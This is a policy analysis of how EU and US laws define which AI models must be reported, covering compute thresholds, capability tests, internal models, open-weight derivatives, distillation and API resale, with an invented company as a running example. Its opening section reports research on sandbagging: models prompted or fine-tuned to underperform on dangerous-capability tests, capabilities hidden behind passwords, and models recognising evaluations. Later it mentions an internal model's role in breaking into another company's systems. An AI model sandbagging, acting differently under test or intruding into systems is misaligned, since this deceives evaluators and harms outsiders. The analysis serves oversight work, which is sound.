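Companies normally want high benchmark scores, but a reporting law based on test scores gives them a reason to want low ones, which makes cheating harder to spot. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted leading models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while still doing well on general tests. They also fine-tuned models to hide particular abilities until a user supplied a password. A company could do the same, or remove some dangerous knowledge before the test and restore it later.

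A model might also do this without its developer's help. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use far better than chance, though less reliably than people could. A model that recognises a test may behave more cautiously than it would for a customer. Evaluators can check for this by reading the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but Martino Lena notes that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor and the monitoring less reliable.

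*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) describes the EU's Code of Practice for these models as separating what a model can do from what it tends to do. A test that a model recognises as a test may still give a fair idea of what it can do, if the model is trying its best. Testers can encourage this by fine-tuning the model to attempt every task, but they need access to the weights or the developer's cooperation.

If the regulator set the test questions and kept them secret, companies would find it harder to tune a model to the test. Like Maldonado, Sexton wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to help keep a capability-based definition up to date. But government testers need access to the model, and Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. The AI Office has stronger powers, since it can run its own evaluations and fine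 a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

The Office is also considering having evaluators work inside the companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a January workshop on giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to a provider's models, staff and documents over an extended period. The topics include whether evaluators should see internal-only models and get notice of new training methods. A company would find it much harder to fool such evaluators with a specially prepared model, but it would probably resist giving them that much access just to establish whether a law applies.

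### The perplexity proposal

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and doesn't require an exam. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to the same article.

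To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability the model assigned to each token in it, given the tokens before. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. If the probabilities for four tokens were 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and their geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

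This measure has advantages for a legal definition. It takes little compute, the model cannot refuse to answer, and nobody has to judge whether an answer is right. It is also another way of expressing the loss that scaling laws describe, so a developer can forecast it before a training run and watch it fall during the run, which is impossible with an exam.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

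The invented company shows why he is probably right. Its post-training turned Base into Main, a far more useful model, but post-training rewards good answers and does little to improve the prediction of ordinary text, so Main could easily have a worse perplexity than Base. A law that used perplexity would therefore miss the kind of progress that compute thresholds already have trouble capturing, and a company near the limit could keep improving its models without crossing it by moving its budget into reinforcement learning. It could also submit a version that post-training had made worse at predicting text. Perplexity also depends on the test passages, since a model can be excellent at predicting computer code and mediocre at predicting Hungarian.

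Perplexity might still be useful as one of several measures. Altman and Brockman proposed it for deciding when companies must show stronger safeguards, which needs more precision than deciding who should file a report.

### Compute first, then tests

If abilities define the category, a regulator needs a way to decide which models to test. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) asks whether the EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate every general-purpose model for systemic risk. The question matters more as compute becomes a less reliable guide, because a general sense of which models are important will miss some. Based on Epoch AI's 2025 counts, fully testing every model above 10^23 FLOP would take roughly six to ten times as much work as testing those above 10^25, and most of that work would go to models that nobody worries about.

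Using compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommended, reduces the amount of testing but misses strong models below the threshold. Requiring developers of models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP to run a short benchmark chosen by the regulator, under fixed conditions, and submit the score would catch many of them. Only models that scored close to the leaders would need full tests. V4-Pro's developer would have had to submit a score about equal to GPT-5's, which would have justified full tests.

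## Release, internal use and number of users as the dividing line

A law can also decide which models to count by who can use them, covering a model from the day it is released or once it has a certain number of users. Release is the easiest event for an outsider to see, because a company that wants customers has to advertise. A journalist can compile a list of released models from press releases and price lists, and an agency can check the filings it receives against that list.

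A rule that counted every released set of weights would count three of the invented company's five models: Main, Small and Tuned. It would miss Base, which hardly matters because nobody outside the company uses it. It would also miss Internal, which is probably the most capable of the five.

### What each law means by release

The EU AI Act uses the term "placing on the market", which means making a model available on the EU market for the first time. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The law firm Freshfields lists the European Commission's examples, which include offering the model through an API, public repository, chatbot or phone app, or copying it onto a customer's own computers. They also include using the model in internal processes, which few people would call a release.

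The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination ...". "Use" covers an API, while "copying" and "modification" cover published weights. Where the customers are matters less than in Europe, because the bill covers foreign as well as interstate commerce. A company that sold Main only in Japan would have deployed it under the bill but would not have placed it on the EU market.

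The American definition of deployment covers only access by third parties. Staff presumably aren't third parties, so giving them access to a model wouldn't count as deploying it. The bill doesn't define "third party", which leaves the status of subsidiaries and contractors unclear. It also excludes access that a developer gives mainly for developing or evaluating the model. If the invented company lent Internal to 200 outside firms for three months and asked for their comments, it could argue that this was an evaluation and that it owed no report.

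A developer that deploys a model confidentially for security reasons may postpone the public report but must still send it to the Under Secretary. This is a sensible arrangement for counting models because it keeps the government's list complete.

California also requires a transparency report at deployment, but other duties start earlier. The definition reproduced by the California Department of Technology counts anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model as a frontier developer, including a person who only "intends to use" enough compute. The FRONTIER Act copies the first phrase but omits "intends to use". It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a company halfway through a training run could argue that no frontier model exists yet.

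This could matter if someone stole an unfinished model. Under the July text, theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident that the developer must report within 72 hours. If thieves took Base, at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the company could say that Base wasn't a frontier model, even though the thieves could post-train it into something like Main.

### From planning to withdrawal

Suppose Main is the company's first frontier model and the company is big enough to count as a large frontier developer under both American texts. The dates below are invented.

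| Date | Event | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February | The company commits chips to the run and knows it will pass 10^25 FLOP | Two-week notice period begins | No duty | No duty |
| 1 March | Training of Base begins | Notice due; the model's lifecycle begins | The company becomes a frontier developer | The company arguably becomes a frontier developer, with 90 days to register |
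| 10 June | Post-training takes Main past 10^26 FLOP | No change | No change | The company is certainly a frontier developer |
| 1 July | Staff start using Main in their work | Main may already be on the market | Internal-use risk summaries cover Main | Internal-use risk summaries cover Main |
| 1 September | Customers get access | Main is on the market | Transparency report due | Transparency report due |
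| Two years later | The company withdraws Main | Duties continue while the model is in use | The company is still a frontier developer | The company is still a frontier developer |

The European notice comes first because the Commission expects providers to plan ahead. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission as saying that training a large model takes "considerable planning", including the early allocation of computing power. A provider can therefore forecast that it will cross the threshold, and the two weeks run from that forecast.

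The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market, and in February the company hasn't placed anything on the market. The early notice makes sense if the company plans to sell Main, but a company that never intends to release a model could argue that it isn't a provider and owes no notice. Whether the Commission hears about such a model in advance therefore depends on whether internal use counts as placing on the market.

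The missing words in the FRONTIER Act could also delay registration by months. If the company qualifies as a large developer on 1 March, it must register by 30 May. If it qualifies only when Main passes 10^26 on 10 June, it has until 8 September, a week after customers get access.

The laws are much vaguer about when the duties end. A company that "has trained" a frontier model meets the American definitions forever, even if it deletes the model and moves into another business. It can stop being a *large* frontier developer if its revenue falls, which would end the heavier duties. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to keep its unredacted audit report for as long as one of its frontier models is deployed, plus five years.

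In Europe, withdrawing Main might not end the duties either. The Commission treats everything the company made from Base as one model, so the entry would stay open while Small was in use. The company has published Small's weights and can't take the copies back. An official list would need a way to mark models as inactive, or the total would never fall.

### Models that never leave the company

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model it had kept internal had the broadest confirmed role. In a September Lawfare article, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) uses the incident to ask whether the AI Act covers internal models, and warns companies not to assume that models kept in-house fall outside it.

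*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives a fuller version of the legal argument, which depends on the difference between models and systems. A system is a model plus the software around it, such as an interface and tools. The Act covers companies that put AI systems into service, including by supplying one for their own use in the EU. According to one of the Act's recitals, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

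Staff rarely work with bare weights. They use a system, such as a chat assistant or a coding agent that can open files and run programs. By this argument, Internal would be on the market from the first day an employee in the EU used it.

Pistillo also considers a more direct argument, that "commercial activity" includes using a model inside one's own business. An EU regulation on deforestation defines the phrase in roughly this way, and the Commission's example of internal processes supports this reading. But it stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and would leave almost no difference between that term and "putting into service". Pistillo finds the argument from systems more persuasive.

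Another argument is that exempting internal systems built on general-purpose models, while covering those built on narrow models, would leave the stronger technology outside the Act.

One argument against coverage is that the same article refers to "putting into service" only for systems. For general-purpose models it refers only to placing on the market, so the drafters may have wanted the Act to cover models only from release. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. And the recital that supports coverage contains an exemption for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

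A company could also rely on two exclusions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or a system goes into service. Pistillo reads this as covering work done *on* a model before anyone uses it, but not work staff later do *with* it. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that exist for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. This exclusion is hard to apply because AI companies use their own models to do AI research.

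To separate science from product development, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions differently from work to improve a product or scale up a process. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour would be science, while a model that designs better training methods for the company's next product would be product development. Pistillo admits that neither scale nor purpose is a clean test, since the Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale and basic research in AI often ends up in the next product.

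Internal would have trouble meeting the "sole purpose" test because it is a general model that staff can use for anything. If they use it to write the code behind Main, that work is also hard to call inessential to a service for others. So the argument for coverage looks stronger, at least for internal models that help to build or run products. The European Commission also takes this position, though the courts may disagree.

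Companies may find it easier to avoid the Act by keeping a system out of the EU. The rule on own use applies to use "in the Union", and it's unclear how the courts will read those words. If the company kept Internal away from its Dublin office, it could say that it hadn't used the system in the Union. The Act also covers foreign systems whose output someone uses in the EU, so it might still cover Internal if the Dublin staff received research results from it. That argument has more steps, and a Commission official would have to know about Internal to make it.

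American law is clearer about internal use but doesn't produce a list of models. California's large frontier developers must send the state a periodic summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has a similar duty, every three months unless the company and the Under Secretary agree on another schedule. Both duties cover the company's internal use as a whole, so one document could cover Internal and ten similar models without revealing how many there were. Requiring one line for each internal model above 10^26 FLOP would fix this with very little extra work.

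### How much a release rule misses

The size of the gap depends on how long companies hold models back. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the best internal models in early 2026 were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones, according to the 2026 revision of Pistillo's commentary. A two-month delay is tolerable for a yearly count, but less so if the purpose is to prevent accidents, since a model can break into another company's systems in that time.

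A developer can also keep a model internal permanently. If companies did this with their strongest models, a count based on release would never include them, and the official total might fall while the risk increased.

### What the AI Office asked in August

The AI Office's August requests for information give some idea of how it handles scope in practice. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission wanted information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. According to *Model access is a supply chain* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Unless, the Office asked how providers prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use once a model is public.

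Mätzler noted that the Office expected providers to have checked the legal criteria for scope themselves. That is efficient, but a provider that has wrongly decided Internal is out of scope would have little reason to mention it.

The number of requests doesn't show how many providers there are either. The Commission didn't name the recipients, and it left out some providers with which it was already in close dialogue, according to Unless. Separately, it asked more than thirty companies about copyright because they had published no summary of their training data.

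Officials may instead learn about an internal model through an incident. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Even when incidents are reported, an agency that relies on those reports learns that a model exists only after something has gone wrong.

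### Counting users

The AI Act also lets the Commission consider how widely people use a model, which the Act calls reach, when deciding whether to designate it. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it. This presumption settles only one of the seven criteria, so the Commission can still decide against designation. The number of registered end users is a separate criterion and has no threshold.

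A widely used model can do harm even if it isn't advanced. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, focuses on bias. A chatbot that always leans slightly towards one side of a political argument does little harm if 500 people use it, but it could shift public opinion if 50 million do. Röttger and colleagues think that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but that this slower kind of harm is almost certainly happening already.

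They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing a question into a chatbot. Someone who merely reads an article that a model wrote doesn't count, because otherwise every internet user would be within reach of every major model. They propose adding up three figures each month, for every company that offers the model:

Reach = registered users of apps and websites + IP addresses of unregistered users + API accounts

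Each figure includes only people who sent more than a minimum number of requests in the month. The minimum should be above one, so that a person who tries the model once doesn't count.

Counting API accounts can miss many users, since one account can belong to a business with millions of customers. Suppose Main has 3 million registered users in the EU and 8,000 business customers with API accounts, one of which is a travel company whose Main-based assistant has 2 million users. The developer would count 3,008,000 users from its own records. If the travel company also reported its users, as the study proposes, the total would be 5,008,000. The Act's presumption wouldn't apply in either case, because 8,000 business users is below the threshold of 10,000.

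Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to be negligible, but they give no measurements. Double counting is likely to grow as more popular apps run on the same few models. In the example, if half of the travel company's users also had accounts with the developer, the true total would be about 4 million people.

The choice of reporting unit also changes the result. The study treats each dated version, such as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, as a separate model. If 5 million people were spread evenly over three dated versions of Main, each version would have about 1.7 million users, and none would pass a threshold of 2 million. Under the Commission's rule, the three versions would count as one model with 5 million users, well above the threshold.

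Röttger and colleagues suggest requiring reports only from companies with thousands of users, which they expect would cover hundreds of companies. Reach would count as a risk factor only for models with millions of users. Nobody knows how users are distributed, so they would start reporting several months before fixing either threshold. They reject public substitutes such as download counts and GitHub stars, which measure popularity rather than use. They also reject surveys, because ChatGPT users often don't know which model answers them. Only the companies know the user figures, so a reach rule gives up the main advantage of a release rule.

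A threshold on users would also exclude Internal, which might have 300 users, all of them employees. The danger from a very capable model doesn't grow in proportion to its number of users. One person with access might be enough to misuse it, and a model that acts autonomously can do harm without any malicious user, as happened with OpenAI's unreleased model at Hugging Face. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk allows for this by accepting foreseeable harm to public safety as an alternative to wide reach.

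## Open weights, fine-tuned copies and distilled models

The invented company knows exactly who uses Internal, because all of the users are its employees. Anyone can download Small's weights, so the company knows almost nothing about that model's users. It can't recall the copies or tell how many exist, where they are or what people have done to them.

Many people alter the models they download. They fine-tune them on their own data, or train an adapter, a small add-on file that changes a model's behaviour without changing the original weights. They quantise models, storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. They also merge models, usually by averaging the weights of closely related models. Each method produces a derivative model, which its maker can publish for others to alter again.

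### How many derivative models exist

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had 2,942,466 public models when the data was collected. Of these, 1,145,805 dated from 2025, an average of more than 3,000 a day.

*Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traced the ancestry of models. Of 2,556,240 models on 3 February 2026, 750,495 had a recorded parent. After removing faulty records, the researchers sorted the models in the family network by how each was made. The rows overlap slightly.

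| Type | Models |
|---|---|
| Base models | 61,386 |
| Fine-tuned models | 243,502 |
| Adapters | 270,177 |
| Quantised copies | 124,908 |
| Merged models | 14,455 |

A single release can have many derivatives. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) describe an IBM language model with 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Of the 18 models derived directly from it, 13 were just quantised copies.

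Very few of these files would interest a safety agency. Only 97,940 of the models in Erfan and colleagues' data, about one in thirty, had more than 100 downloads. Hardly any derive from a model above even the European threshold, though a few open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, are that large. Treating each derivative as a new model would add thousands of entries a day to a register, nearly all of them irrelevant, while a register of large training runs would barely change.

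### How often the ancestry is missing

Hugging Face has an optional field where uploaders can name a model's parent, but nobody verifies it (Bin Adil and Aamir, *modelDNA*, 2026). The share of models that name a parent has hardly changed. It was below 30 percent in early 2025 (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, 2025) and 29.6 percent in August 2025 (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, 2026). Wei and colleagues' figures give 29.4 percent.

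That 70 percent includes models trained from scratch, which have no parent to name. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to how many records are missing. It examines 317,133 language models from January 2025 and finds that more than half have no record of how they were derived. The researchers trained software to guess the missing entries from each model's configuration file and tags. Including the guesses raised the number of traceable family chains from 31,795 to 131,788. Some guesses will be wrong, but the fourfold increase suggests that public records miss most of the reuse.

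*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them. Forty percent of the publishers and 45 percent of the users cited undocumented base models as an obstacle to tracing a model's ancestry. In each group, fewer than a third looked further back than the immediate parent.

The most popular models are much more likely to have a model card, a page describing the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found one for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models, while Laufer and colleagues found one for only 67 percent of models on the whole site.

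An investigator can also check parentage from the weights themselves, because fine-tuning changes them only slightly. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares a small sample of a model's weights with samples from 37 well-known base models. In a test on 15 real models, it identified the parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the candidates, and it never named a wrong one. It can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. The test was small, however, and other researchers have shown that a determined developer can disguise a model's origins.

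Such checks matter when a company denies that its model is related to another. In July 2025 an anonymous group published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen. One statistical pattern in the two models' weights had a correlation of 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied it, and no neutral body could repeat the analysis. An agency could do this for frontier models with fairly little work, since it would need reference samples only from the few open models above its threshold.

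### When the EU treats a modifier as a provider

If the original provider alters a model, the EU still counts one model. For changes by anyone else, the European Commission asks whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

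If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold as the cutoff, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

A modifier that passes the test becomes a provider, but only for its own changes. It must add to the existing documentation and summarise the data it used. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Act presumes the new one is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess the risks. The Commission expects few modifiers to pass the test for now.

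The Commission made the test relative because fine-tuning a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than fine-tuning a small one. A relative test is fair to people who work with small models, but it gives odd results for an agency concerned with how dangerous models are. At 2024 prices, a modifier who spent about $35,000 to add 5 × 10^22 FLOP to a model trained with 1.2 × 10^23 would become a provider, while one who spent about $14 million to add 2 × 10^25 to a model trained with 9 × 10^25 would not.

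The test can also miss gradual growth. Suppose three firms in turn each add 30 percent to the compute of the model they received. The final model has 2.2 times the original compute, but no firm has added more than one third of the compute it started with. The guidelines don't specify whether "the original model" means the one a firm received or the first in the chain.

Fine-tuning a model just below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP creates another gap. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If another firm fine-tuned it with 5 × 10^23 more, the total would pass the threshold, but the firm would not be a provider because it would have added only about 5 percent, far less than the one-third test requires. DeepSeek's own model would still be below the threshold, so neither company would have to notify anyone. The Commission could step in, since the one-third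 test is only indicative, but it would first have to find the model.

### What open models are exempt from

The AI Act exempts providers of some open models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model and, for foreign providers, appointing a representative in the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

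The exemption has four conditions:

- The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A ban on commercial use disqualifies it, as does a rule that companies above a certain number of users need a separate licence.
- The provider must publish the weights, the model's architecture and information on how to use it.
- The provider must not charge for the model, directly or indirectly. Optional paid support is allowed, but a model that people can use only on the provider's own advertising-funded website doesn't qualify.
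- The model must not be a systemic-risk model.

Small took only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but it fails the last condition because the Commission treats it as the same model as Base and Main. A similar model from an unrelated firm could qualify.

Officials can't rely on the licence label to decide who is exempt. Jewitt and colleagues examined models labelled with common permissive licences and found that only 4.2 percent included the full licence text. They argue that without the text it is legally unclear what the developer has permitted.

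### A frontier model that may have no frontier developer

Suppose the invented company had published Base, trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and a software firm had then post-trained it with another 2 × 10^25. The resulting model would have the same total training compute as Main, 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and might be just as capable.

In California, a model that reaches the threshold only through later fine-tuning appears to be a frontier model, because that fine-tuning counts towards the threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also treats the threshold as cumulative. It is much less clear whether anyone is the model's frontier developer.

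The statute's text in the AGORA archive requires that a frontier developer "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. On a personal reading, only the compute a company used itself counts. The software firm used 2 × 10^25 and the invented company used 9 × 10^25 on Base, so neither qualifies as a frontier developer through this model, and nobody would have to publish a transparency report on it. The invented company is a frontier developer because of Internal, but it only has to report incidents involving its own frontier models.

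On a cumulative reading, the compute that went into Base counts toward the software firm's total. The statute measures a person's compute against the "technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model. Those include the original run plus any changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and the preceding model doesn't have to be the developer's own. The software firm would become a frontier developer halfway through its post-training, when the total passed 10^26.

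Under the cumulative reading, every frontier model has a developer, but a model can have thousands of them. If somebody published a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, a student who fine-tuned it on one graphics card would become a frontier developer and have to produce a transparency report before sharing the result. The words about what the person "has used" would also add very little to the definition. The personal reading fits the text better, but it leaves a gap that legislators probably didn't intend. A cautious company should consider both readings. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether this brings them under New York's law, which copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word.

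In the EU, the software firm doesn't become a provider, because the compute it added is less than a third of Base's, at 22 percent. That addition, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is still twice the amount at which a model trained from scratch is presumed to pose systemic risk. The invented company had to notify the Commission about Base, but the Commission wouldn't receive a separate notice about the new model.

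That result depends on the firm knowing Base's training compute. The firm can count a model's parameters from its published weights, but it can't tell from them how many tokens the developer trained it on. If the firm could not estimate Base's compute, the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 would apply, and the firm's addition would be six times that threshold.

| Rule | Status of the software firm | Who must report on the new model |
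|---|---|---|
| California, personal reading | Not a frontier developer | Nobody |
| California, cumulative reading | Frontier developer | The software firm |
| EU, Base's compute known | Not a provider | Nobody separately; the invented company's duties for Base continue |
| EU, Base's compute unknown and impossible to estimate | Provider of a systemic-risk model | The software firm |

California could close its gap by counting a modifier as a frontier developer if the model's total training compute passes 10^26 operations and the modifier added at least, say, 10^25. That would cover the software firm and exempt the student. The California Department of Technology could propose this in its yearly review of the definitions, in which it must consider the views of the open-source community. The modifier would need to know the original model's compute, so the rule would work best if developers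 had to publish that figure along with the weights.

### Why distilled models pass beneath a compute threshold

A fine-tuned, quantised or merged model is built from weights that somebody else trained, so a law can add the compute used in that earlier training to the model's total. A distilled model can start from random weights and learn only from a stronger model's answers. It gains some of the stronger model's abilities, but its total includes none of the compute used to train that model.

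The European rules count the compute used to generate private training data, but this usually changes the total very little. Suppose a rival collected 100 billion tokens from Main, which has 10^12 parameters. Generating them would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the rival's own model took as much compute to train as Small, generating the data would add 4 percent and leave the total at about half the European threshold.

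Counting the compute used to train the stronger model as well would go too far. Ordinary web pages include some chatbot answers, so the total for a model trained on them would include the full training compute of every chatbot that wrote those answers.

New York originally took a different approach. Its 2025 law covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. According to JD Supra, distillation meant using a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. This definition covered the right kind of model but was hard to apply. It excluded student models the same size as their teachers, officials would have needed a test for similar capabilities, and the law didn't say how much of the training data had to come from the larger model.

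The clause was also narrower than it sounds. Training Small would have cost about $3.5 million at 2024 prices, which is below the floor. The law's $100 million spending test for companies would also have excluded a newcomer that distilled one strong model cheaply.

New York's March 2026 amendments removed the clause and adopted California's definition. Maldonado notes that Illinois and the draft Great American AI Act use the same definition, and warns that distillation and compression can produce models that reproduce much of a larger model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. None of the three state laws now mentions distillation in its definition of a frontier model.

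On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

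Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), quoted an American official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If distillation explains most of the progress, a rule on distilled models would catch many of the strong models that a compute threshold misses, but it would still miss many of them if better algorithms contributed as much.

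A rule would also need evidence of distillation. Bin Adil and Aamir's method can't detect it, because the new model's weights don't come from the old one. The company that owns the stronger model may notice suspicious patterns in its API traffic, but it has a commercial interest in accusing rivals. For a reporting law, it would be simpler to ask developers whether they trained on another model's outputs, which model, and roughly how many tokens they used.

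### Who reports for a foreign open model

Much of the world's use of open models involves developers outside the United States and Europe, or developers with no clear nationality. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examines Hugging Face downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of these downloads, American developers for 15.8 percent, and unaffiliated individuals and international online groups together for 57.6 percent. One community account that republishes other developers' models had 16.4 percent, more than DeepSeek's account.

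Under EU rules, a developer is responsible for its model wherever the developer is based. If a Chinese company uploads a general-purpose model to a public site in the course of business, so that Europeans can download it, the company, not the hosting site, is the provider. If training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the company must notify the Commission and appoint a representative in the EU. Below that threshold, the developer of a properly open model does not need a representative, so the Commission may have nobody in Europe to ask whether the compute figure is right.

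A developer can avoid this by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If a European company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider, much as an importer would, and has to document training it had no part in. If twenty companies did the same, the Commission would have twenty providers for one set of weights, and its list would need to record that their models share a parent. Somebody who downloads the model for private use doesn't become a provider.

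American state laws offer less coverage of foreign models. New York's law puts its main duties on large frontier developers, not on whoever runs the model. According to Cooley, it covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, which sounds broad enough to include a foreign model on a Manhattan server. California's law has no explicit territorial limit, but Cooley notes that the state's courts generally presume that its laws don't apply elsewhere. A host that has done no training isn't a frontier developer under either law, even if it charges for access, so nobody else has to file if the foreign developer doesn't.

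So far this gap is mostly theoretical, because the four models that Epoch AI has estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP all came from American companies. V4-Pro used about a tenth of the American laws' compute threshold, so they don't cover it, whoever is responsible for it. An agency could list such models itself without waiting for a filing. It can download the weights, test the model and compare it with known parents, none of which it can do with Internal, but it would still have to estimate the training compute.

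## API resale, cloud hosting and rebranded models

Main is a closed model, so outsiders see it only as an API endpoint or a chat window in an app. There may be several companies between that endpoint and the developer, and each has only part of the information a register needs.

### Five routes from developer to user

| Route | Who knows which model answers | Who knows the customer | Who could file a report |
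|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Cloud marketplace | The cloud company and usually the developer | The cloud company | The developer on the model, the cloud company on its customers |
| Aggregator | The host that answers; the aggregator knows where it sent the request | The aggregator | The developer on the model, the aggregator on its customers |
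| App under its own brand | The app company knows what it ordered | The app company | The developer on the model, the app company on its users |
| Unauthorised resale | Perhaps only the reseller | The reseller, if anyone | Nobody who is likely to |

In a cloud marketplace, a company that rents out computers also sells access to other firms' models. Microsoft offers OpenAI's models this way. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, counted nine companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, that competed to serve Meta's open Llama models. The cloud company opens customers' accounts and bills them. The developer's contract with the cloud company determines what it learns about those customers, and for an open model there may be no contract beyond the licence.

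The cloud company did not train the model, so the duty to file stays with the developer, which may not know how many customers the model has.

An aggregator gives customers one account and one bill for models from many developers. On OpenRouter, for example, the customer picks a model by name and the platform sends the request to a host that runs it. OpenRouter discloses where requests go, but the host may see only the aggregator's account.

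*KeyPooling* (2026) used prompt caches to test whether resellers send different customers' requests through the same upstream account. After processing a long text, a provider stores the work for reuse, normally keeping each account's cache separate. If one customer of a reseller gets the cached result for a text that only another customer has sent, the reseller is probably using the same upstream account for both. Three of the four independent services in the sample returned cached results across customers in this way. On OpenRouter, the models with at least one route showing this pattern carried 4.03 trillion tokens, or 7.1 percent of the platform's total, though some of those tokens will have taken other routes.

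An app company such as the travel firm in the earlier example knows which model it ordered and who its users are, but the users see only the firm's brand. If the firm buys Main through an aggregator, Main's developer may not know the firm exists.

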